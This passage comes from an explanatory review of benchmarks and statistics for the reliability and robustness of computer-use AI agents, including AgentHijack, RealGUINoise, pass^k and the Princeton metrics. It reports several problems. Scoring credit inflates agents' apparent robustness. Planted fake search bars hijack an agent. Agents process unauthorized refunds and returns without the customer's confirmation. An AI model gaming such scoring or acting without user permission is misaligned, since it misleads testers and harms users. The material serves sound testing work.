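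The locked screen put the UI-TARS models at a disadvantage because their prompt left out the computer's password, which the general models' prompt included. Without it, a UI-TARS agent shouldn't have completed anything, yet the three models scored between 8% and 10%. They may have guessed the password, which was "password", but a more likely explanation is the scoring rule described earlier, under which an agent that runs out of steps gets credit for recognising an impossible task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's clean score of 24.21% is close to the 23.5% that Lu and colleagues found under that rule and well above the 18.2% they found without it.

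Such credit makes agents look more robust than they are, because anomalies cannot reduce it. If 5.3 points of each score came from it, the model's retention ratio with pop-ups would be 0.26 (4.98/18.91) instead of 0.42.

By contrast, the lost connection leaves many *OSWorld* tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, unaffected, so an agent can keep most of its score without noticing that anything is wrong. On tasks that need the internet, the sensible response is to tell the user, but a test of finished tasks gives no credit for that.

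### An agent built for these disturbances

Sun and colleagues also built AgentHijack-Agent by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B further and adding an observer. The training adapts GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, by applying a randomly chosen visual disturbance to each attempt. An attempt earns 1 point for success and loses 1 if its answer is in the wrong format. If all the attempts fail, a stored successful attempt replaces one of them, as in the work of Lu and colleagues.

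The observer is a second copy of the trained model. Before the task, it checks for the two problems on its list, a login screen and a lost connection, which are exactly the two environment errors in the benchmark. If it finds one, it requests a repair, and the agent then works on the repaired computer. During the task, the observer compares the screenshots from before and after each action and writes down what changed, so that the agent doesn't mistake an accidental click for its own action.

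This raised the average over the nine disturbances from 18.13% to 22.34%. The clean score also rose, from 24.21% to 27.80%, so the retention ratio improved only from 0.75 to 0.80. Most of that improvement came from two disturbances. Success with pop-ups doubled to 21.51%, and success with the locked screen nearly doubled to 20.15% because somebody else unlocked the screen for the agent. Without the pop-ups and the two repaired errors, the ratio over the other six disturbances was 0.83 before and 0.82 after. The agent completed more tasks under those six because it was more capable, but they still made it fail about the same share of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

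Reporting a locked screen is still the right thing to do, and a real user could then type the password. But the benefit depends on someone being there to act on the report. The training also used 128 of the benchmark's own tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks, as with the agent that Lu and colleagues trained.

### Newer models and 42 kinds of noise

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *RealGUINoise*. They created disturbed versions of 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks by editing saved copies of websites and the source code of Android apps. Their 42 kinds of noise fall into four groups. Visual noise changes how the page looks, temporal noise delays or interrupts it, behavioural noise changes how it reacts, and logical noise adds confusing or contradictory content.

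They tested seven agents, six of them running on GPT-5.5. Claude Computer Use, Anthropic's own software, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts of up to ten steps at each version of a task, and one success in three was enough. Every agent lost some of its success:

| Agent | Clean | Disturbed | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | 85.6% | 71.4% | 0.83 |
| WebVoyager | 31.3% | 17.9% | 0.57 |
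| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | 40.0% | 25.7% | 0.64 |
| AppAgent (phone) | 40.0% | 8.6% | 0.21 |

OpenManus had the highest ratio, 0.86, and the other two web agents, Claude Computer Use and Browser-Use, fell between OpenManus and WebVoyager. All four agents in the table used the same model, so the large differences between them come mainly from their scaffolds and the kinds of tasks they did. The phone results are less certain because 40% of 35 tasks is only 14 tasks. Mobile-Agent-E kept nine of them and AppAgent kept three.

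Counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds understates how much anomalies reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent's chance of success on a single attempt falls from 80% to 50%, a retention ratio of 0.63. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts falls only from 99.2% to 87.5%, a ratio of 0.88. A user who asks for one train ticket gets one attempt, so the smaller ratio is the relevant one. The understatement is larger for strong agents than for weak ones, so this scoring particularly inflates the measured robustness of Self-Operating Computer.

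Temporal noise did the most harm, eliminating an average of 35.3% of clean successes, and visual noise did the least, at 16.0%. An incoming phone call, a notification and a window embedded in the page each eliminated every success, while a grey blur had almost no effect. The 207 tasks were spread over 42 kinds of noise, so the result for each kind rests on only a few tasks.

Visual noise reduced Claude Computer Use's successes by only 6.6%, but Browser-Use's by 41.4%. Claude works only from screenshots and answers with coordinates, whereas Browser-Use also reads the page's code and picks elements from it. In *ComponentBench*, by contrast, clutter hurt agents that work from pixels but not those that read the page as a list. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on the kind of noise. Much of the visual noise here covers the page with banners, videos and embedded windows, and a list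 may not show that a button is underneath one. Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways. OpenManus's successes fell by just 6.2%, but it received no screenshots in this test, so much of the noise was invisible to it.

### Changes in the route

*RealGUINoise* also measures how far an anomaly changes what an agent does on the way to its result. The *action difference rate* lines up the steps of a disturbed run with those of a clean run and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other:

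ADR = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of steps that differ, D the number missing from the disturbed run, I the number of extra steps, and N the length of the clean run. For example, a clean ticket purchase might take twelve steps. When a banner appears, the agent opens the preferences window by mistake, closes it and carries on as before. These two extra steps give a rate of 2/12, or 0.17.

The agents' averages ranged from 0.79 to 1.34, so most of the steps typically changed. Even when the clean run and the disturbed run both succeeded, the average was 0.81. But two clean runs of the same agent would also differ, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the 0.81 the noise caused. A low average isn't necessarily good. AppAgent had the lowest average and the lowest success rate, perhaps because it gave up early, while Self-Operating Computer had the highest of both.

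The safety results are easier to interpret. GPT-5.5, which judged all the runs, marked a run as unsafe if the agent did something on a list of harmful actions or reached a harmful result. Claude Computer Use had no unsafe step in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones. For AppAgent, the share fell from 100% to 54.3%.

Some of the noise was deceptive, however, including fake search bars and misleading video thumbnails. In one task, an agent looking up a calorie count typed its question into a search box the testers had added and ended up on a page reading "You are hijacked!". It went back but never found the answer. As with the pop-ups in *AgentHijack*, the result combines the effects of harmless anomalies and traps, so it overstates the danger from ordinary banners and slow pages.

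GPT-5.5 also powered six of the agents it judged. In a pilot study, its verdicts matched people's 94% of the time on success and 97% of the time on safety. That is reassuring, but models that judge agents' work tend to count failures as successes. If GPT-5.5 did so more often on disturbed pages, agents would look more robust than they are.

### Where the results agree

In these tests, an agent's score on clean screens was a poor predictor of its robustness. The two phone agents in *RealGUINoise* scored about the same on clean screens but very differently on disturbed ones. Of the three UI-TARS models, the one that did best on a clean desktop did worst with pop-ups.

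Disturbances that only change the look of a screen usually do little harm. Stars and subtitles reduced every UI-TARS model's success rate by less than a fifth, and in the phone experiments by Gan and colleagues, agents coped much better with a partly obscured screen than with one that stopped responding. The more harmful anomalies leave the agent with something to do before it can return to its task, such as dealing with a phone call or finishing an installation. Shrinking the screenshot is an exception, because it adds no extra steps but makes every click harder to aim.

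None of these tests covers the strongest current agents. *GUI-Robust*, *D-GARA* and *AgentHijack* mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are much newer, but Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have since overtaken them. *AgentNoiseBench*, another 2026 benchmark, adds noise to agents that search and call other software, so it doesn't test screen use.

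Operator, ChatGPT agent and ChatGPT Work are also missing. Wu and colleagues left out agents built into commercial products because their interfaces don't allow controlled tests. An outsider could still run a simple test by putting two copies of a booking page online, one with a cookie banner, and giving the agent the same request for each. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time on the clean copy and 40% with the banner, about 20 attempts on each copy would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the banner only lowers success to 72%, a retention ratio of 0.9, it would take about 440 attempts on each.

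## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

A tester has to repeat each task several times to find out whether an agent that bought the right ticket today would buy it again tomorrow on the same page. Comparing runs with and without a cookie banner shows only how much the banner lowers an agent's average success rate.

### At least once or every time

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate for a single attempt, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. pass@k suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a computer program with automatic tests, while pass^k suits work where every attempt must succeed, such as buying a ticket every Friday.

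A tester who runs a task n times and sees c successes can estimate both:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula for pass^k therefore gives the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and the formula for pass@k gives the share with at least one success. The tester calculates both shares for each task and then averages them over the tasks.

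In OpenAI's trials, Operator found a suitable Seattle townhouse in three of ten attempts. Ten runs contain 120 groups of three. Of these, 35 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Only one contains three successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%. A user who could run the search three times and recognise a good result would usually get one, but three correct searches in a row would be very rare. On the concert hall task with hints, Operator succeeded in eight of ten attempts, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%.

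Across OpenAI's eight requests, the success rate was 71%, pass@3 was 91% and pass^3 was 53%. Pass^3 is higher than the 36% given by cubing the average success rate because Operator's successes were concentrated on a few requests that it almost never failed.

### How pass^k began

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. The agent chats with a customer played by GPT-4 and uses software commands, rather than a screen, to look up and change orders or flight bookings under the company's rules. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

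GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2% (0.61^8), so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time. Part of the inconsistency came from the simulated customer, whose wording varied between attempts. Real customers' wording varies too, so a company would still want to know about this inconsistency.

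These scores predate corrections that other researchers made to many of the tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, using the corrected retail and airline tasks. It measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. For Operator's eight requests, this ratio would be 0.74.

Recent agents can still be inconsistent, or consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of the tasks. In one set of results, pass@3 and pass^3 were equal only because the agent failed every time, which made both zero.

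### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about an agent's true success rate. If p̂ is the share of n runs that succeeded, the *Wilson interval* gives a 95% range for the true rate:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, eight successes in ten runs give a range of 49% to 94% for the chance of success on a single attempt. The chance of three successes in a row could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 84%, so the estimate of 47% is very rough. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the range for a single attempt narrows to 71–87%.

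The same problem affects the comparison between the two concert-hall requests. The 7% chance given earlier is a p-value of 0.07 from *Fisher's exact test*, which takes the total of 11 successes in 20 runs as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two requests at least this unevenly. If OpenAI had run each request 20 times and seen the same success rates, the p-value would have been about 0.004.

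A perfect record can also mislead. Operator made the Spotify playlist in all ten attempts, but an agent that fails now and then can easily succeed ten times in a row. If f is the true failure rate, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For ten perfect runs, the exact limit is 26%, and the shortcut 3/n gives 30%. To show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the conditions stay the same, so it doesn't apply if a website later changes its layout.

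### Desktop tasks solved only some of the time

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents repeatedly on the desktop tasks in *OSWorld*. An agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% all ten times. On the other tasks it solved, about 42% of the total, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

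These figures help explain why picking the best of ten attempts, as Behavior Judge does, raised a similar agent's score to only 69.9%. The agent probably never solved about a fifth of the tasks, and the judge missed some successes on the others. The comparison is rough because the agent's single-run scores differed between the two studies.

To look for causes, the researchers changed one condition at a time and ran each task three times:

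| Model | Success on one run | pass^3 | pass^3 with cosmetic changes | pass^3 with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

The cosmetic changes altered how the computer looked but not how it worked. Claude's single-run success fell by only 2.7 points, but its pass^3 fell by 5.5. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues checked whether such a fall could be chance with McNemar's test, which squares the z from the previous section's paired test. They applied it to the tasks that an agent solved in every run. Claude had a net loss of 20 such tasks, more than chance would readily explain, while GPT-5's net loss of ten could be chance.

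Clearer instructions helped all three models, and GPT-5 most of all. Operator also did better when the concert-hall request included hints. But the researchers used the grading programs to write the clearer instructions, so they could state exactly what the graders would check. Users know what they want but may not think to say it. In another test, a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after each failure, and the agent could retry up to five times. Kimi's pass^3 rose to 63.4%, compared with 49.6% when the agent learned only that it had failed. An agent that asks good questions could get some of the same benefit.

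Models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, but this explained only part of the inconsistency between runs. Developers can turn the randomness off by setting the *temperature* to zero. Doing so raised pass^3 from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5 but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even at temperature zero, both models solved fewer tasks in all three runs than in a single run.

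### Twelve metrics for four dimensions

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University turned their four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Success kept under tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
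| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violation does |

If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if four runs agree and 0.04 if only three do. An agent that always fails therefore has perfect consistency, so the metric is meaningful only alongside the success rate. Using only five runs also raises the score slightly. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, which Rabanser and colleagues corrected in the version they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026.

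Each robustness metric is a retention ratio capped at 1. Because chance can lower a score but can't raise it above 1, an agent unaffected by faults will average slightly below 1.

To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is. If c is that confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

If an agent reports 90% confidence after every ticket purchase but half of the purchases are wrong, its score is 0.59. Reporting 50% every time would be better calibrated and score 0.75, but the user still wouldn't know which tickets to check. That requires *discrimination*, the chance that the agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure.

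Safety combines how often violations happen with how bad they are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 40% of tasks gets the same score, 0.9, as one that commits a serious violation in 10%. Most users would prefer the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, but this formula can hide them too.

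The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. An outside reviewer on the site PREreview objected that the right weights depend on how the agent is used, and asked whether some of the metrics measure the same thing. Anyone choosing an agent will learn more from the separate results.

### Small gains over 24 months

The Princeton study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They also did 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

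The researchers ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They also tested five rewordings of each instruction, changed data formats, and injected faults into calls to outside tools with a probability of 0.2.

Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low even for the newest models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to do a task.

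Recent models were better calibrated, but their confidence often didn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. On τ-bench, most models' confidence separated the two no better than chance. The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

Most models succeeded almost as often as usual when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered success more, by amounts that varied widely between models. A user who writes "leaving Friday AM" instead of "departing Friday morning" may therefore cause more failures than a tool that briefly stops responding.

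These results have important limits. With only 26 airline tasks, each task is worth almost four points. The researchers used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and a scaffold with different rules for retrying or asking for help might have given different results. The PREreview reviewer called such rules the main way developers improve reliability in practice. GPT-4o judged the safety violations, and it may have missed some. The agents also worked through software tools rather than a mouse and keyboard, so the results don't show how reliably agents use a screen.

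### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study, against the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy. Short of it, two agents with the same success rate can still differ in whether their users can predict the failures, like the two ticket-buying agents compared earlier.

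A highly capable agent must also be fairly consistent, even if it still sometimes fails. If A is an agent's average success rate, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)². This minimum is only 0.04 at a success rate of 60%, so agents with that rate can differ widely in consistency. It rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

An agent that almost always succeeds on clean pages may not be robust or safe, because it can still fail on disturbed pages, and its rare failures can be serious.

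In *New Paper*, a post about the earlier preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that they could be wrong, and that unpredictable failures may not matter once they are rare enough. For agents that work alone in high-stakes settings, they put that point at a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. By the 3/n rule, confirming a success rate in this range would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure, so an agent might reach it long before anyone could confirm it by testing.

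They also think going from 99% to 99.9% reliability will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They therefore don't expect perfect reliability in about three years, which is when a straight line through the past results would reach it.

### Why tool faults do less harm than screen anomalies

These agents kept nearly all of their success under tool faults, while pop-ups and frozen screens did a lot of damage in the tests described earlier. The main difference is probably that most tool faults come with an error message. About 90% of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, refusals because of too many requests, or failed connections. The other 10% were incomplete, garbled or empty responses that the agent had to recognise as faults by itself.

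The message "Too Many Requests" indicates that an agent's action failed and roughly why. A click that lands on a cookie banner produces no such message, so the agent has to detect the failure from the missing list of trains. Tool faults are often easier to fix as well, because repeating the same call may be enough, while many screen anomalies require extra steps.

The injected faults were also rarer than the probability of 0.2 suggests. In the procedure that Rabanser and colleagues published, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times by itself, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees the fault only if all three retries fail:

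0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the experiment ran as published, only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. In a task with 20 calls, an agent would have about a 35% chance of meeting any fault and about a 4% chance of meeting one without a clear error message. The high scores therefore show that agents cope with occasional, clearly labelled errors, but they are little evidence of how agents handle anomalies they have to notice themselves.

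This explanation is an inference, since the tool tests and screen tests used different tasks and agents. A tester could check it by giving the same agent the same failure in both forms. For example, a booking tool could return the text "session expired" in one version, and a website could show a login page in the other.

### A test protocol for one agent

These methods can be combined to test whether one agent is reliable enough for a particular job:

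1. Choose the tasks, anomalies, step limit, number of runs and minimum acceptable results before the first run.
2. Run every task several times on clean pages and the same number of times with an anomaly, in random order. Reset the computer and the accounts between runs.
3. Calculate the success rates, retention ratio and pass^k, with intervals.
4. Count how often the anomaly threw the agent off course, and how often the agent recovered.
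5. Compare the number of steps on tasks that succeeded under both conditions.
6. Count correct and unnecessary hand-backs to the user.
7. Check the full record of every run for broken rules, including the runs that succeeded.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model, scaffold or website changes.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends setting minimum results before the runs and not combining the metrics into one score. Fixing the number of runs matters because a tester can otherwise stop after a lucky streak. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run has a 12.5% chance of passing three runs in a row. If the tester makes up to ten runs and stops after any three successes in a row, the agent's chance of passing rises to 51%.

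### A worked example

Suppose a tester chooses 40 booking tasks and runs each one five times on clean pages and five times with an anomaly, for 400 runs in total. The 200 runs in each condition don't carry as much information as 200 different tasks would, because repeated runs of one task tend to have similar results. With T tasks and K runs of each, the effective number of independent runs is

T × K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

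where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. In Operator's eight requests, ρ was about 0.4. At that value, 200 runs are worth about 77 independent ones. Adding tasks is therefore the better way to pin down an average success rate, while adding runs gives a better estimate of pass^k for each task.

The agent succeeds in 160 of the clean runs (80%) and 128 of the disturbed ones (64%), so its retention ratio is 0.8. To find the margin of error, the tester calculates the drop in success for each task. If these drops average 16 points with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin is 1.96 × 30/√40, or about 9 points. The true average drop is then probably between 7 and 25 points.

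The anomaly throws the agent off course in 60 of the 200 disturbed runs, for example by making it open the wrong window. It gets back to a usable page in 20 of those, so its recovery rate is 33%, with an interval of roughly 23% to 46%. If e is the share of runs that go off course and r is the recovery rate, the retention ratio is

R = 1 − e(1 − r)

This gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.8, which matches the success rates. The formula assumes that the agent finishes the task as often after a recovery as on an undisturbed run. An agent that went off course in only 20% of runs but never recovered would also have a ratio of 0.8. Its developer should work on recovery, while the agent in the example has room to improve both at staying on course and at recovering.

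On tasks the agent completes both with and without the anomaly, it typically takes 12 steps on clean pages and 15 on pages with the anomaly. The tester should leave out failed runs, because an agent that gives up early would seem efficient. The three extra steps can be attributed to the anomaly only if they exceed the normal variation between clean runs.

A login page appears in 40 of the disturbed runs, and the agent correctly hands control to the user in 34 of them (85%). It also hands over control in 8 of the other 160 runs (5%), interrupting the user unnecessarily. A person should log in after each correct handover so that the agent can continue.

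Checking only the final result can miss broken rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in τ-bench could get full marks after processing a return without the customer's confirmation. If the booking agent never pays without permission in 400 runs, the 3/n rule puts its true rate of doing so below about 0.75%. This limit is less certain because the runs repeat the same tasks. If violations occur, the tester should describe the worst ones and report the average, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) advised the US standards agency.

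After a model update, the tester repeats the same 40 tasks. The agent now solves six tasks in every run that it previously failed at least once, but it fails at least once on 14 tasks that it used to solve every time. McNemar's test gives (6 − 14)²/(6 + 14), or 3.2, which is below the usual threshold of 3.84, so chance could explain the decline. The tester should run those 14 tasks again before relying on the new version, especially if any of them involves a payment.
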